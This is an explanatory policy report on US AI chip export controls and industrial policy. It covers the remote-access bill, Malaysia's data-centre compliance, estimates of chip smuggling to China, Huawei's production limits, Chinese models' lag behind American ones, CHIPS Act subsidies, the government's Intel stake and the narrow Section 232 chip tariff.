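A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle much of the dispute by adding remote access to the activities that BIS can license, alongside exports and transfers. Michael Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor a Senate version, but the bill has not become law. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

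BIS had lobbied for the bill, which is awkward now that it claims to have most of the power already. But courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress did not pass, and BIS could say that it only wanted Congress to remove any doubt.

The November rule does not apply to chips in American data centres, because they have never left the country. A Chinese company that loses its capacity in Johor could in principle rent the same chips in Virginia, unless another restriction applies, such as the one on helping foreign military intelligence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says that the bill is also meant to bring some foreign use of American data centres under export law, and that cloud companies would need to do more to identify their customers.

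The Commerce Department had already proposed customer checks of this kind in January 2024. American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and record details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. These requirements relied on an order Trump signed in January 2021. The proposal also included a requirement to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, which relied on Biden's 2023 order, since revoked. The department did not finalise the proposal under Biden and does not appear to have done so since. The US government currently requires more information about the customers of a data centre in Malaysia than about those of one in Virginia.

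The main objection to new legislation is that it could harm the United States itself. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* accepts that the bill would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop AI and military equipment, but expects it to also limit American innovation.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and its government has chosen to cooperate. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply with the US rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said Malaysia was discussing the rule with Washington and expected to find common ground.

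Compliance will be difficult, partly because nobody in the government knows how many Chinese customers Malaysian data centres have. Johari's ministry has only begun to collect the information and is still asking Washington what the rule means. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the analyst Royce Tan notes that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Many of them provide only the building and power for other companies' servers, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. This is a serious problem, because BIS counts it against sellers when they cannot answer, even if they honestly do not know. Malaysia is drafting a law on data-centre disclosure, but the government does not expect to bring it to parliament until 2027, perhaps after the February deadline.

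The economic damage could be fairly small. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst-case estimate from CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the rule could cut economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. The estimate assumes a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Amir argued that Western companies dominate large-scale cloud capacity in Malaysia and mostly use it themselves.

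Data centres built for Chinese AI companies have more to lose. A property consultant in The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) says investors in Johor have become more selective but have not left. On 24 November the United States also put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist over suspected chip diversion, and Malaysia told its data centres not to host or serve them.

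## Have the chip export controls worked?

The Biden administration introduced the controls to slow China's military modernisation, and outsiders have no good way to measure that. Analysts instead look at how many AI chips China has, how many it can make, how good its models are, and whether the American lead is growing. The controls have had a large effect on chips. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and its own factories probably can't close the gap this decade. The effect on models has been much smaller. The best Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average, and it is unclear whether that gap is growing.

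### How much computing power China has

China accounts for about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022, according to Epoch AI's customs data. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) leads to a similar figure. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. This implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 9 per cent of the world total. The true figure could well be higher. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify.

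Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that a fifth of their computing power is in other countries, which implies about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million, but its main conclusion is that nobody knows the actual number. The remote-access rule of November 2026 should reduce the total, but it is too recent for there to be any data on its effect.

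Chinese chips also need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and supplies its computers with 170 megawatts. That many H100s would need about 100 megawatts.

### How many chips smugglers bring in

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. It added up the chips in public allegations, reduced the total for claims that might be false, and increased it for undetected smuggling. It also estimated the size of the black market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each might sell in a year. The two methods gave median estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

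| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its black-market model from CNAS. Epoch AI's biggest guess is that 25 per cent of smuggling comes to light, but the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and no court has ruled on either.

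Trade statistics provide separate evidence on chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three men who worked for the server maker Supermicro. They allegedly sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and more than $510 million worth went on to China. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, the men set up dummy servers in Supermicro packaging for inspectors to find after the real ones had left. The Chip Security Act would accept inspections as an alternative to electronic location checks, and this case is a good argument for the electronic checks.

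Other smugglers allegedly relied on false paperwork. *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling* (Real America's Voice) describes a network whose workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. In a related case, a Texas businessman pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of $160 million worth of chips. Strohm and Shepard's *Two Chinese nationals held in US for smuggling Nvidia AI chips* reports that the California company ALX Solutions sent at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but was paid from Hong Kong and China. In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of another California company over $300 million worth of servers, some allegedly for the Chinese government. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Tom's Hardware) adds that Taiwan had indicted nine people the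 month before over exports of Nvidia's B300.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but under Epoch AI's model it is also possible that none did.

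The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later it inspected a Megaspeed site with the Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the two departments said they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

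The "no sell" listing may not have stopped the supply. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, and Megaspeed says it obeys all laws. The United States did not blacklist Megaspeed until 24 November 2026, about two years after the investigation began. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings.

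The case also involved Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. MeriTalk identifies her as a Megaspeed executive. Beijing denies the spying allegation, and the US attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An internal investigation continues, and the company has set up a board committee on export controls.

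Huang had long said there was no evidence of chip diversion, but Jeffrey Kessler of BIS contradicted him, Quartz reported. His claim can no longer be defended after the prosecutions since then, especially the guilty plea.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei almost doubled its output of AI chips in a year but still fell further behind Nvidia, which makes more chips and much faster ones. The figures below are medians from an Epoch AI model of Huawei's memory supplies.

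| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Computing power, 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's 2026 output would reach only 6 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) got a similar result by assuming very high production of 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's computing power would be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

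High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 have a slower type of memory, and most of the rest depend on the stockpile or on smuggled parts. Even if Huawei spent over $40 billion smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

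Chinese memory production is growing quickly. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, will probably increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. By then, the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. SMIC, Huawei's foundry, cannot buy EUV machines, so its best process in mass production fits only 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips fits 224 million.

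Reliable figures for SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, are hard to find, but Huawei's designs are a clue. Its main 2025 chip combined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 2026 model uses two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to waste fewer. In the simplest model:

yield = e^(−D × A)

A is the area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. If D were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, 26 per cent of the larger pieces and 45 per cent of the smaller ones would work.

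The controls on chipmaking machines and memory restrict Huawei the most, and would still do so if the United States let China buy as many finished Nvidia chips as it wanted.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary a lot, partly because some measure it in time and others in test scores. Epoch AI uses its combined index of test results. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, ran its own tests on DeepSeek's V4 Pro (reported by The Decoder). Stanford University's AI Index (summarised in Business Today, 2026) and Bloomberg Intelligence (in The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*) both compare the scores of the best models.

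| Who | Period or model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months, and widening |
| Stanford | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May |

Stanford concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. By Epoch AI's index, however, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The estimates in months are probably the better guide, because two models that score 95 and 97 per cent on a test look almost equal even if the weaker one came out a year later. Published tests may also overstate the ability of Chinese models. DeepSeek described V4 as roughly level with the American models of the time, but V4 did worse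 on CAISI's private tests, especially in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

CAISI's finding that the gap was widening predates Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 tests Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those tests, so K3 was probably still behind, but not by much.

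The American lead is much larger in revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Low prices and Chinese companies' lower spending on software could explain part of the gap, but a chip shortage also limits how many customers an AI firm can serve.

### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek first became famous for needing few chips. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The H800 was a slowed-down H100 that Nvidia could legally sell in China, so V3 mostly shows that the 2022 rule was too loose, though many people took it as proof that the controls had failed.

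According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that computing power was the main difference between China and the United States, and that differences in talent and models followed from it. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, checked it with institutions that had invested in the company. Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and said it had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA*. He wanted to cut the gap to between three and six months.

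Liang also gave an example of a model too large for DeepSeek to train. According to OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, he said that training a model with 800 billion active weights would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. The most powerful Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so this would require the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, five times what DeepSeek has.

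He had a reason to stress the shortage, since he was raising money to buy more chips. But DeepSeek's experience with Huawei supports his claim. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. They could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had also used them for some of the training, but it isn't clear which part. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in training. On their figures, the 16,000 chips Huawei had set aside for DeepSeek could plausibly handle all the queries from its current users. They found no proof that V4's initial training took place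 on Huawei hardware.

The best evidence that China can train a large model without Nvidia comes from another company. Meituan, which runs a food-delivery business, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses about 48 billion weights at a time and learned from 35 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token:

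6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Meituan's training run took about 33 days. They consider the company's account plausible, although it did not publish the duration or how efficiently the chips ran. LongCat is much weaker than the leading models. A training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend chips and about five days on the same number of GB300s. Chinese companies can evidently work around the controls, but they need far more chips and time, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

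### What the controls have cost

Nvidia has lost most of a large market. China provided about 13 per cent of its revenue in the financial year before the H20 ban (Misra, Mo and colleagues, 2025, *Nvidia will KI-Chip "H20" wieder nach China verkaufen*). Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the ban in April 2025. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025 (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). In May 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50, and that the market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. A 50 per cent share would have brought Nvidia $25 billion that year.

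That overstates the loss, because TSMC's advanced lines are full and Nvidia can sell its chips elsewhere. Nvidia had no H20 sales in China in one quarter, and its total revenue reached a record $57 billion in the next. The company has kept growing under the controls, but they have made it more dependent on a few American customers.

Huawei has gained much of what Nvidia lost. Its AI chip revenue could reach $12 billion in 2026, up at least 60 per cent, according to Financial Times figures in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026). Shares in the memory maker CXMT rose by nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading, and ByteDance has agreed to buy $7 billion worth of memory from CXMT. Beijing has helped by limiting purchases of American chips, and it also told companies to stop using foreign ones, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities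 take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (2025).

China's strongest retaliation has been its restrictions on rare earths. In the 2025 trade talks, Washington wanted China to relax them, and Beijing asked for American technology in return, according to AWP's *Nvidia-Chef*. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of the later truce. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Washington has also held off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and CXMT. The decision on CXMT may matter most, because the company is the main Chinese supplier of the memory that Huawei lacks, and a listing would make it harder for CXMT to buy American equipment.

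### Do the controls fund a rival?

Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 because they had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. This argument is most convincing for software. Nvidia's CUDA programming tools are good partly because the world's best AI developers use them and report problems. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's tools instead, those tools will improve in the same way. Huawei could compete with Nvidia in other countries once it has chips to spare. Epoch AI thinks this is possible but says the process has barely begun and that Huawei's software is years behind.

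The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports the controls, answers that Huawei cannot meet demand even in China because it can't get enough manufacturing equipment. It also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, so American sales would do little to hold Huawei back. Beijing's treatment of the H200 in 2026 fits that prediction well.

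The evidence for the next few years favours supporters of the controls. When memory supply limits Huawei's output, extra customers bring it money but do little to increase production, so an Nvidia chip sold to China mostly adds to the country's total. If most of the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China were H200s, they had about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make this year.

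The critics' argument concerns the 2030s, when Chinese memory will be more plentiful and Huawei may have spent a decade of revenue from a protected market on research. Under optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but it would be more than half of what Nvidia will produce in 2026 and would give Huawei plenty of chips to sell abroad.

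Supporters also have to explain why the controls matter if Chinese models are only months behind. Their best answer is that a government or company needs many chips to use AI widely, as well as to train it. They also argue, less convincingly, that the gap would have been smaller without the controls, which may be true but is very hard to show.

### Why there is no clean comparison

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how China would have done without them, and too much else changed at the same time to know that. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). With so much less money, many Chinese developers would have had fewer chips than American ones even without the controls. Lack of money is a weaker explanation for any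 shortage at ByteDance or Alibaba, which can afford to buy chips in very large numbers.

Chinese developers also learned from published American research, and US officials and companies accuse some of them of unauthorised "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. If that is true, the gap between American and Chinese models is narrow partly because Chinese companies benefited from American computing power they never had to buy.

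Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't show whether the controls worked, because they were never one fixed policy. Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 for a year and the H20 for longer, Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad until November 2026, and Beijing now blocks many of the sales that Washington allows. China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so not all of Huawei's growth is a response to the controls.

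Stockpiles also delay the effects. Huawei has been using up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory since the United States restricted it, so 2027 should be the first full year in which the shortage affects production. By then, CXMT will be making much more memory of its own.

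## What has the United States gained from chip subsidies, shareholdings and tariffs?

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but very few of the chips are made in the United States. Export controls don't address this, so the US government has also tried to increase domestic chipmaking, using subsidies since 2022 and shareholdings and tariffs since 2025. The clearest result is a group of factories in Arizona, one of which already makes millions of advanced processors. The government also has a large paper profit on its Intel shares. These policies have so far helped production of AI chips less than that of other chips, because even AI chips made in Arizona have to go to Asia for packaging.

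### What the CHIPS and Science Act pays for

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 with votes from both parties. It provided $39 billion for companies to build or expand chip factories in the United States, and $11 billion for research. According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), Congress set aside $2 billion of the manufacturing money for older types of chip, which cars and weapons still need, and allowed the Commerce Department to spend up to $6 billion of it on the cost of loans and loan guarantees. That cost is mostly the losses the government expects, so $6 billion can support a much larger amount of lending.

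The Act also created a tax credit, which may end up worth more than the grants. At first a company could subtract 25 per cent of the cost of a chip factory and its equipment from its tax bill, and in 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35 per cent. The credit has no overall limit. If $100 billion of spending qualified, the credit would cost the government $35 billion, nearly as much as the whole manufacturing fund. A company must start construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*, so companies have had a strong incentive to break ground this year.

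Grants come with more conditions. The Commerce Department negotiates a contract with each company and pays in instalments as the company reaches milestones, such as finishing a building or starting production. For ten years, a recipient may not significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China or other countries of concern. It also may not use the grant to buy back its own shares. Under the Biden administration's terms, a company with more than $150 million in grants had to share some of its earnings with the government if a project did much better than forecast.

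By January 2025 the department had awarded 19 companies $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects. The Trump administration kept the programme and has since added nine projects, for a total of 49 at 24 companies, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's spending watchdog. The trade publication Manufacturing Dive reports GAO's figure for the money paid out as $13.1 billion, about a third of the manufacturing fund.

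Companies had met all their required milestones on time as of April 2026, but the department had amended its agreements with 14 of them, and some of the amendments changed the milestones.

The department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the research programme's $11 billion, saying it needed to align the money with the administration's priorities. The congressional news service Legis1 reports that the cancellations conflict with requirements Congress had written into law. They most affected the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body that the law requires the department to set up. The watchdog found the department's plan to re-establish the center too vague.

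### What companies have built

TSMC has built the most. It announced a $12 billion Arizona factory in 2020, two years before the Act, and now plans to spend $265 billion on ten factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* and Mint's *‘No more wafers’* describe the site's progress. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes.

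| Arizona factory | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| First | In volume production since late 2024, on a 4-nanometre process |
| Second | Building finished, equipment going in, production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Under construction since 2025, and due to make 2-nanometre chips |
| Fourth | Under construction since March 2026 |
| Fifth | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 |

At the December ceremony, AMD's chief executive said the company had shipped millions of server processors made in Arizona. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the site this year. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, also announced $100 billion of investment, and Trump said this took the total to $365 billion. Stein (2026) reports in *Trump Breaks Ground On Largest Foreign Investment In US History* that TSMC then clarified that it had already promised the $100 billion in July and that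 the total was still $265 billion.

The other large projects are further behind. Intel has one new factory running in Arizona and does not expect the next until 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). In February 2025 it postponed the opening of its first Ohio factory, originally planned for 2025, to 2030 or 2031. Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas, had no major customer until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips in July 2025. At the time, Samsung planned to start production in 2026. Micron, the only American maker of high-bandwidth memory, began building a factory in New York in January 2026 but does not expect it to produce chips until about 2030. Its new factory in Idaho should produce its first wafers in 2027.

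Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that less than 2 per cent of the cutting-edge chips Americans use were made in the United States, and that the share is heading for 40 and then 50 per cent. The first figure seems to apply to the period before the Arizona site opened. The 40 and 50 per cent figures are goals, because they depend on factories that mostly do not exist yet.

It is hard to say how much TSMC would have built without subsidies and tariffs. Its grant of up to $6.6 billion is only 2.5 per cent of the $265 billion, although the government awarded it for an earlier plan with three factories. Trump credits his tariffs, while TSMC cites demand from American customers. Demand is probably the biggest factor, since Wei told his customers at the ceremony, half joking, that he had no more wafers to share with them. Public money still affects where TSMC builds. The company has told officials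 in Texas that a property tax cut would be a deciding factor for a planned $22.6 billion factory there, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*.

### Why the government became Intel's shareholder

In August 2025 the Trump administration began asking for shares in return for subsidies. Intel was still waiting for $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. It agreed to accept the money as payment for new shares:

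433.3 million shares × $20.47 = $8.87 billion

The government got a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel for money it had already promised to give the company. Intel describes the holding as passive. The government has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and with limited exceptions it must vote the way the board recommends. It also has a warrant that lets it buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 per cent. This discourages Intel from selling its factories, because the government could then buy shares cheaply at the other shareholders' expense.

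The government gave up some control in exchange. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants, and the deal removed the government's right to reclaim that money or share in the profits. A week later Intel said that it had received the $5.7 billion earlier than planned and that the amended contract had also dropped the project milestones, which had tied payments to progress on its factories. The government now gains from any rise in Intel's share price, whether or not the rise comes from that progress.

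The value of the US government's stake in Intel rose a great deal and then fell sharply. Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) records the early gains, and *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) follows the stake from its peak in June to early November.

| Date | Share price | Value of 433.3 million shares |
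|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (purchase) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| 24 April 2026 | About $83 | About $36 billion |
| 22 June 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61 billion |
| 30 October 2026 | $65.76 | $28.5 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion |

In July Trump said "we" had made $60 or $70 billion. Even at the June peak, the gain was about $52 billion, and by 6 November it was $15.5 billion. That is still an excellent return on paper, but the government could not easily collect it because selling that much would probably push the price down.

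The share price is also a poor measure of whether the deal has helped American chipmaking. Much of Intel's recovery comes from Xeon, its line of ordinary server processors. Its data-centre revenue rose 78 per cent in a year, to $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Above all, Washington wants Intel to provide an American alternative to TSMC, and there is much less sign of that. Intel (2026) reported foundry revenue of $6.7 billion for the quarter, but subtracted $6.3 billion for sales between its own divisions. Most of those sales were presumably the foundry's, so outside customers probably bought well under $1 billion of its work.

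The Commerce Department has since made shareholding a regular part of the programme, and now considers the equity a company offers when setting the size of its award. In December 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing a new light source for EUV lithography, in return for shares. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent for $874 million in seven companies. These letters precede final agreements, so the sums may change.

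### The dispute over federal shareholdings

The government also has stakes in a rare-earth miner and several quantum computing firms, as well as a "golden share" with special rights in U.S. Steel. No agency keeps a complete list. *Fortune* counted 17 holdings at the Commerce Department, seven at the Defense Department, six at the Development Finance Corporation and two at the Energy Department, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of its investigation.

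Of these four, only the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up in 2018 to finance projects abroad, has clear legal authority to hold shares. The authority of the others is less certain, but a court may never rule on it, because Intel agreed to its deal and taxpayers usually cannot sue over how the government spends money.

The budget does not show what the shares are worth. Federal rules treat the purchase as a single payment and make little provision for tracking the return. The Commerce Department at one point valued the Intel stake at $42 billion in its books, but that value does not seem to appear in any federal budget document. Congress has neither authorised the current shareholdings nor given them a special inspector general, though it did both when the government bought company shares on a large scale during the 2008 financial crisis.

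The Commerce Department has a conflict of interest. It holds the government's Intel shares, and it also licenses chip exports, investigates chip imports and awards grants to Intel's competitors. It could raise the value of its shares by treating those competitors badly, though there is no public evidence that it has. Trump also has a personal conflict. Ethics filings show that accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says Trump's children manage his assets in a trust.

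The administration argues that taxpayers should share the gains when their money helps a company. The $15.5 billion gain on Intel supports this, since a plain grant would not have produced it. But Biden's profit-sharing rule had a similar purpose and did not require the government to own part of a company it regulates. The gain also does not resolve the objections about legal authority and record-keeping. Congress could address both by passing a law to specify which agencies may hold shares and how they must report them.

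### A tariff built around two chips

Tariffs are the third instrument. In August 2025 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on chips, with an exemption for companies that had committed to building in the United States (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*). The tariff he imposed in January 2026 was far narrower.

The legal basis for the tariffs is Section 232, the law on imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department sent Trump its report on chips in December 2025. Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) gives the report's main finding, that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but "fully manufactures" only about 10 per cent of those it needs. The 10 per cent figure covers all types of chip, so it cannot be compared with Lutnick's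 figure for the most advanced ones. Outsiders could not check the figure in January because the department had not published its report.

The tariff is 25 per cent. It covers a chip, or a product containing one, only if the chip falls within one of two bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second;
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second.

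Nvidia's H200 falls in the first band and AMD's MI325X in the second. Both also fall within the limits of the January export rule for China. Most US uses are exempt, including research, repairs, start-ups, consumer electronics, factories and the public sector. Large data centres are also exempt, which the proclamation defines as those needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI.

| Import | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Duty |
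|---|---|---|---|
| H200, for re-export to China | 15,800 | 4,800 | 25% |
| H200, for a new 200-megawatt American AI data centre | 15,800 | 4,800 | None, because the use is exempt |
| H200, for a new 50-megawatt American AI data centre | 15,800 | 4,800 | 25%, unless another exemption applies |
| H100, for any use | 15,800 | 3,350 | None, because its memory is too slow |
| B200, for any use | 36,000 | About 8,000 | None, because it is too powerful |

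In practice, the tariff is mainly the 25 per cent charge on Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China. Customs normally refunds most of the duty on goods that an importer later exports, but the proclamation rules out such refunds. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the measure as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

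In the first half of 2026, companies imported $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units, the customs category that includes servers, and paid hardly any of the 25 per cent chip tariff on them, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). The full tariff would have been almost $36 billion. The exemption spares American AI companies a large extra cost, but it also removes the tariff's incentive to buy chips made in America.

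### The second phase that has not arrived

The proclamation also described a second phase. The department recommended that a broader tariff on chips follow the end of trade talks, at a "significant" rate and with relief for companies that invest in American production. It also had to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026 to the president, who would then decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026) found in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the department had not published this report by late August.

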